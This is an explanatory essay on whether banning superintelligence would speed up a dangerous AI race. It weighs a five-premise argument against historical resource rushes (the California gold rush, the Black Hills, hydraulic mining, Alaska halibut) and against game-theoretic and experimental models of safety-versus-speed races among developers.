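# Do bans speed up dangerous technology? Racing between AI developers and the gold-rush analogy

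## The claim that a ban can speed up what it forbids

One objection to banning a dangerous technology is that the ban can speed up its development. The argument is that the technology is still worth having and people who ignore the ban face no competition from those who obey it, so they build it sooner and more carelessly than anyone would have without the ban. This objection could apply to any powerful technology, but the current dispute is mostly about artificial intelligence, because scientists, campaigners and some members of the US Congress want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

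### Who is racing, and for what

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Developers run very large amounts of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the model until it does well at the tasks they set. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), more data and more computing power have steadily improved performance for at least a decade. Better algorithms also help because they get more out of the same chips. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (Leahy and Alfour) cites an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the original development of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000, and that training its equivalent today costs about $73.

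Companies do most of this work. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Many American officials also see a contest between the United States and China, and it is close. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American and Chinese models differ by only 2.7 percent in overall performance. It is less clear whether Beijing is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt it because they don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, but they add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

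A company benefits from being first because customers and investors go to whoever has the best product. The benefit to a state is more speculative. AI systems already do much of the engineering behind the next AI systems, and if this feedback sped up, a small lead might quickly grow into a large one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and some writers think the first country to reach superintelligence this way could dominate all the others. President Trump puts it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Others expect a lead to be lost through espionage, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) counts a durable technological lead among the false promises of AI policy. Who is right hardly matters for the argument about bans, because competitors hurry if they believe in the reward.

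### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The technology is very valuable to whoever builds it first.
2. A ban does not remove that value.
3. A ban does remove some of the competitors, mainly those who obey the law.
4. The competitors who remain therefore gain more from winning.
5. Competitors who gain more from winning hurry more and take less care.

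The conclusion is that the ban brings the technology sooner, and in a more dangerous form.

A gold rush is a natural analogy. Suppose a government closes a goldfield. The law-abiding miners go home, but the gold remains. Those who stay can hope for a bigger share, and because the police may arrive at any moment, they dig fast without propping up the tunnels.

Premise 2 looks obvious for gold, which sells whether or not it was mined legally, but people dispute it for superintelligence. A forum essay, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, argues that the prize would outweigh any punishment. To put the argument in simplified form, let V be the value of being the only one to have superintelligence, p the chance that a secret project gets there, L the loss from being caught, and S the value of leaving things as they are. Cheating then has the higher expected value whenever pV − (1 − p)L > S. If V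 is astronomically large, as the essay assumes, this holds even when p is small.

This argument depends on V, and supporters of a ban deny that V is large, or even positive. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a country that understood this would have no incentive to rush. This is a good reply for leaders who share that belief, but a weaker one for leaders who think the danger is real but uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may see no danger, but they also have little reason to pursue it.

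Premise 3 holds only if the ban stops some competitors but not others, leaving a smaller group of racers with more to gain. If everyone evades the ban, it removes no competitors, and if everyone obeys it, it removes all of them.

The step to premise 4 does not follow as it stands. Suppose four equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each has one chance in four of winning, so its expected gain is 25. If a ban removes two of them, each survivor's expected gain doubles to 50. But a competitor's stakes in a race are the difference between what it gets if it wins and what it gets if a rival wins, and that difference is still 100. Each survivor also has fewer rivals to fear. If the ban removes three companies, the last one has no rivals to make it hurry. Premise 4 is more plausible where the ban makes the prize itself bigger, for example because the one company that defies it can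 sell to customers whom nobody else may serve.

The objection to premise 5 is that a ban can strengthen the motive to hurry while taking away the means, and the premises cover only the motive. The miner who digs at night may be desperate to finish, but he cannot order heavy machinery or hire a large crew without giving himself away. An AI developer in hiding has the same trouble getting chips, electricity and staff.

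### Speed, care and risk

People who say that a ban "backfires" may mean that the dangerous capability arrives sooner, that developers do less testing and safety work before moving on to the next system, or that a catastrophe becomes more likely, whoever causes it. They switch between these claims as if one always implied the others.

An example with invented numbers shows that a ban can slow a technology and still make it more dangerous. Without a ban, a careful company would build a dangerous system in five years, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A ban stops that company and leaves only a secretive rival, which needs eight years and cuts corners, so its system carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The ban delays the system by three years but triples the risk. If the ban also keeps chips from the rival, so that it has only a one in five chance of ever finishing, the total risk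 falls to one fifth of 30 percent, or 6 percent. That is lower than the 10 percent without a ban, even though the rival is as careless as before.

Evidence that a ban slows development or makes developers careless is not enough to show whether it makes people safer or less safe. That also depends on how likely the careless developers are to succeed.

An open race tends to make development both faster and less careful. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time left for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and to draw money and people away from that work. Safety time is the time available for safety work before a dangerous capability arrives. A restriction that slows progress adds safety time, but the extra years help only if someone uses them, and in the first version of the example nobody careful is left to do so.

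### Five kinds of restriction

So far, "ban" has meant any rule that keeps some developers from building. These rules differ in whom they stop and for how long, and the argument applies more strongly to some than to others.

If a legislature passes a ban in January that takes effect in December, the ban removes nobody until December, so premise 3 is false for most of the year. Developers may still rush, because they may be able to keep whatever they finish before the ban takes effect. They would then be rushing to meet a deadline, which is not part of any of the five premises.

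The premises and the goldfield analogy describe a ban that is in force and has no fixed end. How well they describe it depends largely on whether violations can be detected. Brookings' 2023 commentary *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to get and have countless legitimate uses. This matters for premise 3 because more competitors stay in the race when violations are harder to detect.

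A pause ends on a set date or when some condition is met. The same commentary was a response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, which in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Brookings predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would want to extend the halt and others to lift it, and that companies could not plan their hiring or research in the meantime. Because a paused competitor expects to resume, it is still in the race and has every reason to stay ready.

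One-sided restraint binds one company or country while its rivals stay free. Premise 3 is plainly true in this case, and nobody has to work in secret. Leahy and Alfour argue against one such measure, a US ban on new data centres. They say AI companies would put the same money and talent into better algorithms, which would get more out of existing data centres, or would build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Both write for ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence, so supporters of a prohibition also accept a version of the argument, applied to a restriction on one input in one country.

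A common rule binds every competitor equally, and inspection lets each of them check that the others comply. If it works, it stops everyone at once, so no smaller group keeps racing. But such a rule is hard to reach. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, expects no company to slow down, because they all "want others to slow down while they keep running." He is speaking of American firms, in a state newspaper, but an American official could say the same of Chinese ones. Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined, which would deal with the fear of stopping first but would not make inspection any easier. Inspection could also become harder in the long run, when Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

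### Calls for a prohibition, and the opposition

The best-known call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, and the number kept growing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense". He has a point, because a prohibition that ends when two conditions are met is a pause, though possibly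 a very long one. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, or whether one country should begin before the others.

Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI would welcome a country banning superintelligence on its own, because they think an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that builds it. They oppose unilateral bans on what they call precursors, such as chips and today's AI models, because the country would give up their economic and military uses.

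Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and make international agreements a goal of US policy. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House version would generally cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Until other countries signed up, the United States would be restraining itself alone. Both versions went to committee and neither has become law, but the Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an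 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Opponents mostly make a different objection from the one in the five premises. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, holds that prohibiting advanced AI would halt scientific progress and weaken the American economy and national security. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September 2026 that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Both ITIF and Johnson assume that a ban would slow American developers, and neither claims that it would bring superintelligence sooner. Johnson worries about who gets there first. *AI pause will likely backfire*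 (Belrose) comes closer to the five-premise argument, warning that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

Abiri attacks the kind of reasoning that Johnson relies on. He argues that governments that drop safeguards for fear of a rival gain no lasting strength and end up sharing a danger with that rival. He was writing a year earlier, against deregulation and in favour of stronger rules. One can accept his argument and still doubt that a ban is the right rule.

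## Resource rushes and what restrictions did to them

A gold rush is one case of a more general problem. When an unclaimed resource goes to whoever takes it first, people spend time and money trying to get there before others, which does not make the resource more valuable. Economists call this rent dissipation because the spending uses up the rent, which is what the resource yields beyond what the same labour and money would earn elsewhere.

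### Why people arrive too early

In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, the economist Haddock gives the example of free student tickets to a college football game. If the team is popular, students lose sleep to queue before dawn, which does not increase the number of seats in the stadium.

For land, he adapts Yoram Barzel's 1968 model of the timing of inventions. Farmers in the East earn 200 a year. An empty plot in the West would yield the same in year t, and its yield rises by ten each year because the western population is growing. Before year t the plot yields less than an eastern farm, so it should stay empty until then. But whoever holds it in year t gets all the later gains, so it pays to move one year early and lose ten. Another farmer can see this and will move two years early, and so on. If farmers discount future income at 10 percent a year, the plot is settled ten years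 early. Valued in year t, the settler's losses by then come to 1,100, the same as all the later gains from the plot, so the new land has made nobody richer.

Competitors can waste effort as well as time. Suppose ten claimants compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A claimant who spends x, while the others together spend Y, can expect to gain 100x/(x + Y) − x. It does best to spend until one more unit of spending adds one unit of expected prize, which happens when 100Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all ten are alike, Y is 9x, so each spends 9 and together they spend 90 to win 100.

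The same formula shows what happens if a ban removes some of the claimants and nobody replaces them.

| Claimants left | Each spends | All spend together | Each can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

This gives critics of bans an argument that is not among the five premises. The prize is no bigger than before, but the two remaining competitors each try almost three times as hard, because with fewer rivals each unit of effort raises the chance of winning by more. Total effort still falls. If total effort determines how soon somebody finds gold, the ban delays the discovery.

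The table leaves out newcomers. Haddock argues that when a claim pays better than other work, more people join the race until it no longer does. If outsiders can ignore the ban as easily as those still digging, they will replace the people it removed, and the total amount of digging will not fall.

Some rushes waste much less. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a study of water claims in the American West, finds no basis for rent dissipation even in a rush, as long as others recognised each claim and nobody knew in advance where the best sites were. Waste also depends on what a claim covers. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes rules that give the first possessor the whole stock of a resource from rules that give him only what he takes out at one time. Unlike a fisherman, who owns only the fish he has caught,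 a miner with a secure claim owns the gold still in the ground and can dig at his own pace.

### How secure a claim was in California

According to McDowell (2024), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, miners in the California gold rush were remarkably law-abiding, but their claims in 1848 and 1849 gave them barely more than a right to use the ground. This differs from the legend, in which a miner kept his claim secure by shooting anyone who tried to take it. The miners later wrote down their rules at public meetings.

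Economists disagree about how much protection these rules gave. In John Umbeck's widely accepted account, the mining districts' codes created secure property where there was no effective legal authority. *Order Without Law* disputes this, describing the rush as an open race for a small number of rich deposits. It finds that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of claim-holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2011) adds that jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim, because the rules often favoured whoever would work the ground sooner.

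If Clay and Wright are right, a miner who stopped work to make his claim safer risked losing it to someone who kept working. The mining codes were common rules that the competing miners wrote themselves and, on McDowell's evidence, obeyed, and they kept the peace without slowing anyone down.

### The Black Hills, closed and then open

The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 closed all of the Black Hills, in present-day South Dakota, to outsiders by setting them aside for the Lakota's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". Smithsonian Magazine's *Ulysses S. Grant Launched an Illegal War Against the Plains Indians* describes how the closure failed. In July 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an army expedition into the hills, took two prospectors along, and reported gold in "paying quantities". The country was in an economic depression, and newspapers played up the report.

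*The Report of Captain John Mix* records that a party of twenty-eight left Sioux City, Iowa, on 6 October. They wintered in a log stockade and found about forty dollars' worth of gold before the army removed them in the spring, according to the South Dakota State Historical Society's *A Time of Strife*. *A Time of Strife* estimates that perhaps 800 prospectors got past the soldiers the next year, while Smithsonian Magazine counts more than a thousand within a year of Custer's discovery. President Grant told a Lakota delegation in May 1875 that he could not keep the miners out, which was largely true because he had so few troops.

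The government then tried to buy the mining rights, but the Lakota refused its price. On 3 November 1875 Grant decided to leave the orders against miners in place but stop enforcing them. Six days later General Philip Sheridan passed this on in a confidential letter, writing that the army should offer "no fixed resistance" to miners going in. Thousands of miners then entered the hills. The government went to war with the Lakota in 1876 and forced them to give up the hills in 1877.

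The written prohibition stayed the same after November 1875, but soldiers stopped enforcing it, and the number of miners rose as a result. Nothing suggests that the closure brought miners sooner than an open goldfield would have. The discovery of gold started the rush, and the army held it back for about a year, though not very well.

One episode does support the critics of bans. When General George Crook evicted miners in July 1875, he suggested that they first record their claims to secure them for when the country opened up. A miner who trusted this advice had good reason to trespass early, since anyone who waited for the legal opening might find the best ground taken. Miners could plausibly hope to keep their claims, because Haddock notes that squatters on other public land sometimes obtained title afterwards through political awards. A ban encourages early violations if people expect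 it to end and the violators to keep what they took.

### The end of hydraulic mining in the Sierra Nevada

Nine years later a court in California restricted a method of mining but left the gold open to everyone. Hydraulic miners blasted hillsides with explosives and washed out the gold with high-pressure water. James (1999), in *Time and the persistence of alluvium*, estimates that they produced more than a billion cubic metres of sediment in the northern Sierra Nevada between 1853 and 1884. The sediment filled river channels and made floods worse for farmers and towns in the Sacramento Valley.

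Edwards Woodruff, who owned property in the valley town of Marysville, sued one of the largest mining companies in 1882. Judge Lorenzo Sawyer decided *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co* in his favour on 7 January 1884. Sawyer forbade the company to dump its waste into the rivers but, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Turning Water to Gold* points out, did not hold hydraulic mining itself illegal. Most companies found that mining no longer paid once they had to contain the run-off, and the industry virtually ended, according to a roadside marker transcribed by HMDB, a database of historical markers.

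Some hydraulic mining continued after the ruling, both legally and illegally. The North Bloomfield company was soon discharging waste into a creek again, and the court fined it $1,500 for contempt. From 1893 Congress allowed hydraulic mining under licence if the miners held back the sediment, usually behind a dam. James finds that licensed mines produced at least 24 million cubic metres of sediment between 1893 and 1953, about 2.4 percent of the earlier total. That averages 400,000 cubic metres a year, compared with about 32 million before the ruling.

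Nobody recorded how much the illegal mines produced. James warns that unlicensed digging, and licensed miners who flushed sediment through their reservoirs, would make the true figure higher than the official one. But illegal miners would have had to produce seven times as much as licensed ones to bring the industry back to even a tenth of its old rate, and mining on that scale is hard to hide from people who live downstream. In old river measurements, James also found a rise in water levels on the lower American River between 1923 and 1937 that licensed mining does not fully explain. Possible causes include unlicensed mining, the movement of older sediment, and a lack of large floods.

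The licensed miners were not especially careful. One of their dams failed after two years and another after five, and much of the sediment still reached the valley. The ruling also did not cover the Klamath-Trinity Mountains, where hydraulic mining continued until the 1950s, according to Malakoff Diggins State Park's *Sawyer Decision*.

Even so, this restriction was the clearest success of the three, and it succeeded because premise 2 of the argument was false. The gold was still in the hills, but washing it out had been profitable only while other people paid for the damage. Once the companies had to pay, they had much less to gain by breaking the law. They were also easy to catch, because washing away a mountainside is much harder to hide than panning a creek.

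### Halibut in a day

The Alaska halibut fishery is the best historical evidence that a restriction can cause a dangerous rush. Regulators had long limited the yearly catch and closed the season when the fleet reached the limit. Until 1995 almost anyone with a licence could fish. Crews owned no share of the catch until the fish were on board, so each crew tried to take as much as it could before the others used up the limit.

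Haddock explains why a limit of this kind intensifies the race. If it protects the stock and makes fishing more profitable, more boats join. They cannot increase the total catch, so they spend their money on getting to the fish sooner. The regulators then had to shorten the season to stop the larger fleet from overfishing, and the owners responded with still more fishing power. Kotlarov (2018) reports in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* that the season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing each other in an opening of two or three days. They still regularly exceeded the limit, so the short season did not even protect the fish.

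In 1992 the halibut fleet had two 24-hour openings. "It's chaotic, it's crazy, it's blood and guts," an official of the halibut commission told the Los Angeles Times (1992). The newspaper blamed the chaos partly on "gold-rush dreams". Crews went out in any weather and worked without sleep. Some set more lines than they could haul back in time and abandoned the rest with fish still on them.

In 1995 regulators gave each boat owner a fixed share of the yearly catch, based on past landings. Owners kept their share whether they fished in March or October, and the season grew to about ten months. *Transition from Open Access to Quota Based Fishery Management Regimes in Alaska* (Hughes and Woodley, 2007) reports that the fleet shrank from 3,450 boats in 1994 to 1,279 in 2005, while the total catch limit stayed much the same.

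Fishing seems to have become safer, though it is hard to say by how much. Coast Guard rescue missions for the halibut fleet fell from 33 in 1994 to 7 in 1996. Hughes and Woodley count 33 boats and 14 lives lost between 1989 and 1994, and 27 boats and 11 lives between 1995 and 2005. Deaths fell from about 2.3 a year to one a year if the later period lasted eleven years, but Hughes and Woodley also call it "six years", which would make the later rate about 1.8. They had not yet adjusted for the smaller fleet or the longer season. In a survey they cite, 85 percent of quota holders said the system had made halibut fishing safer, but quota holders had been given something valuable and may have been inclined to speak well of it.

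The quotas also had drawbacks. Kotlarov reports that they moved income from fish processors to boat owners, and that some researchers partly blame the quotas for the decline of remote fishing villages.

Safety rules can help even while a race continues, as they did in a neighbouring fishery. Boats hunting crab in the Bering Sea kept racing until 2005. Many capsized, often on the way to the fishing grounds before the season opened, because their captains had loaded too many traps. In 1999 the Coast Guard began to stop overloaded boats from leaving port, which prevented the most dangerous way of hurrying even though crews had as much reason to hurry as before. Hughes and Woodley describe the change as a major break in the trend of deaths.

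### How far the analogy reaches AI

A rule that let AI companies train their systems only at certain times, and left the whole reward to whoever finished first, would repeat the design of the halibut season. Alaska's remedy would be harder to repeat, because regulators can divide a catch of 43 million pounds among thousands of owners but not the position of being first to superintelligence. They could share out the profits from superintelligence or the computing power that goes into it, but either plan would need an authority that all the competitors obey. Alaska had one because the United States had closed its waters to foreign fleets in 1976. Haddock described this difficulty in 1986, writing that if governments can gain by taking control of unowned resources, they will compete with each other to do so.

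Gold also differs from AI in that miners use it up, leaving little for latecomers. An AI developer who starts late can still build much the same system as the leader, usually for less money, so developers have less reason to hurry. Haddock makes a similar point about patents. The sooner an inventor's exclusive rights expire, the smaller the loss he will accept in order to be early. How hard AI developers race should therefore depend on how long they expect a lead to last. If they think a small lead would grow into permanent dominance, as believers in an intelligence explosion do, they have the same reason to hurry as gold miners.

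However, a ban is harder to keep when the banned method can be copied. A goldfield needs no guards once the gold is gone, but a method for building superintelligence would remain usable by anyone who learned or stole it, so the ban would have to last as long as the danger did. Today's frontier developers resemble the hydraulic companies, since they need large, expensive sites that are hard to hide. If ordinary computers are one day enough to build superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues expect, enforcement would be more like the army's search for prospectors in the Black Hills.

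Accidents in the two races also harm different people. When a badly propped tunnel collapses, it kills the miner and his crew, but rivals at the next claim can carry on, so they have no selfish reason to care how he props it. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm rival developers and people outside the race. A developer that cuts corners therefore puts much of the risk on others, as the hydraulic companies did, and this gives its rivals a selfish reason to restrain it. The valley farmers had a similar reason to restrain the hydraulic companies, and they won in court, but they sued only after three decades of damage. The worst AI accidents people fear would leave no survivors to sue.

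Supporters of a ban argue that AI, unlike gold, may be worthless to a winner who cannot control it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts raises the same doubt in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She distinguishes whether people are racing from whether the situation rewards racing. Chess champions, for example, may play as hard as they can, but they are making a mistake if all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do the same, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

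In this image, whether a city should leave its horse outside depends on whether each horse adds to the danger. Suppose each horse has a 20 percent chance of holding soldiers who would sack every city, not only the one that let them in. If only the first horse matters, the danger is 20 percent whoever wins, and each city would rather have the treasure for itself. If every horse adds its own danger, a second one raises the total to 36 percent, and a city that joins in accepts much more danger for a chance of treasure. Either way, the cities are safest if all the horses stay outside. Grace criticizes people who assume their rivals will race and so give up on persuading them not to.

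## How competition makes developers give up safety

Grace's cities can only let the horse in or leave it outside. An AI developer also chooses how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between teams. The paper first came out as a report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It gives formal support to the fifth premise of the argument against bans, that competitors with more to gain from winning take less care. In the model, each competitor is also usually more careful when there are fewer of them.

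### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

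Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is therefore how much a team loses if a rival succeeds instead, as a share of the value of its own success. A bigger prize does not make teams less careful if it is also bigger for those who come second.

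Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the safety level from which no team would gain by departing alone. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because a rival would succeed with probability s and the team would then lose e. The expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

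s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the safety level is 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With two teams and the same enmity and µ, the chance of disaster is zero.

When a ban leaves fewer teams in the race between AI developers, the remaining teams take more care, because each is more likely to win and so to suffer from its own safety shortcuts. This differs from the contest over a fixed prize, where each remaining claimant spent more after a ban.

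When teams know their own capability, strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks to improve their chances. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it by dropping to just under s − Δ, for an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader is any safer than that, the second team gains by overtaking it. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.25.

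The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the danger, and adding teams nearly always does. A higher µ lowers it, because winning then depends more on capability and less on skimping on safety. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

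Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, qualify the part of this result about knowledge of rivals. In their model, two states compete, and the one with the lower score sometimes wins by luck. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. When a small lead matters less, public knowledge makes the race safer, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them.

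Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Both states then take even less care, because each state's precautions protect it less. If every horse adds to the danger, Grace's cities have more reason to stay out of the race, but the added danger may also make competitors who are already in it more reckless.

### Fewer teams, more enmity

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. A ban would also reduce the number of teams, but in a less friendly way, and it might increase the enmity among those that remain. An American company may mind losing to a secret foreign project much more than losing to another American company.

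If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger rises with enmity multiplied by the number of teams. A ban that cuts five teams to two reduces the danger as long as enmity stays below two and a half times its old level. If enmity starts at 0.3 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster before the ban is 33 percent. After the ban, it is 17 percent if enmity rises to 0.6, and 44 percent if enmity rises to 0.9.

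The break-even enmity in this example is 0.75, or 0.76 if teams know their own capabilities and 0.65 if they know everyone's. If enmity starts at 0.5, no increase up to the model's maximum of 1 cancels the benefit of going from five teams to two, as the table shows.

A ban that stops only one team in five has much less room for error, because its benefit disappears if enmity rises by more than a quarter. In this model, the worst ban is therefore one that removes few teams and raises enmity among the rest.

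Having fewer teams can also increase the danger when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. Weak teams take more risks, but a weak team is unlikely to come first when there are many competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. A ban that cut the number of teams from five to two would therefore more than double the danger, though from a low level.

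Enmity could also fall if the United States alone banned the technology, because the remaining teams might all come from one country and be on better terms with each other. This would be an improvement by the model's measure, which is the chance of disaster regardless of who wins. Speaker Johnson would not see it as an improvement, because he fears a Chinese victory.

Other results support the link between the number of competitors and danger. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources, and splitting the industry into more competitors moves resources towards speed. The link depends on the assumption that careless development is faster. Rendall and colleagues share this assumption and warn that whoever is prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence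 first.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out much of what a ban is meant to do. Some team always builds the AI, and the model has no timeline, so a ban cannot prevent, delay or hasten it. Teams choose their safety level once, whereas a real company might slow down as it saw the danger getting closer. Teams also know what winning is worth, unlike Grace's cities, which cannot see inside the horse. No team can stop, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* mentions a newer model in which firms choose their pace and a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing.

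### When regulation helps and when it costs too much

Developers also learn from each other's success. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs over many rounds and tend to imitate whoever earns more. Safe developers give up some earnings in every round to take precautions. Unsafe ones keep those earnings and work s times as fast (s now stands for speed), but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything they earned. A third type starts out safe and then copies its opponent's previous move.

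When the final prize is close, it matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe developers can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones can also expect half, and they get it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

But safe behaviour does not spread as soon as p passes this threshold. A safe developer who meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. Over one race against each type, the safe developer wins half a prize and the unsafe one wins one and a half, three times as much. Safe behaviour therefore takes over only if

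p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 50 percent faster, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers neglect safety even though they would all be better off if none did, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, they work safely anyway, so a safety rule changes nothing. Below 33 percent, a rule makes them worse off because the lost speed outweighs the benefit of fewer disasters.

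When the prize is far away, steady earnings matter more, and most developers behave safely without any rule. Han and colleagues find that some developers are then more cautious than is good for them, and that less monitoring would raise welfare.

These results support opponents of regulation less than they may seem to. The model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff and counts no harm to anyone outside the race, even in the version where developers share the damage from a disaster. By this measure, a 50 percent gain in speed justifies a 30 percent chance of disaster, which makes sense if the disaster is a failed product but not if it is a loss of control over superintelligence. The model also shows regulation causing lost progress, which is the objection ITIF raises, rather than a faster or more dangerous race.

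The range of risks in which regulation is needed grows when more than two developers compete in each race, because one unsafe competitor can beat all the safe ones. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that the range shrinks when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. They suggest that regulators could then influence everyone by focusing on the few developers with many competitors.

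### A race between volunteers

Simulated developers follow programmed rules. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

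The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe surprisingly often. With a maximum risk of 90 percent and a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8. Yet people in this group chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time after the first round. People also chose it 56 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent, and 64 percent of the time when it was 10 percent.

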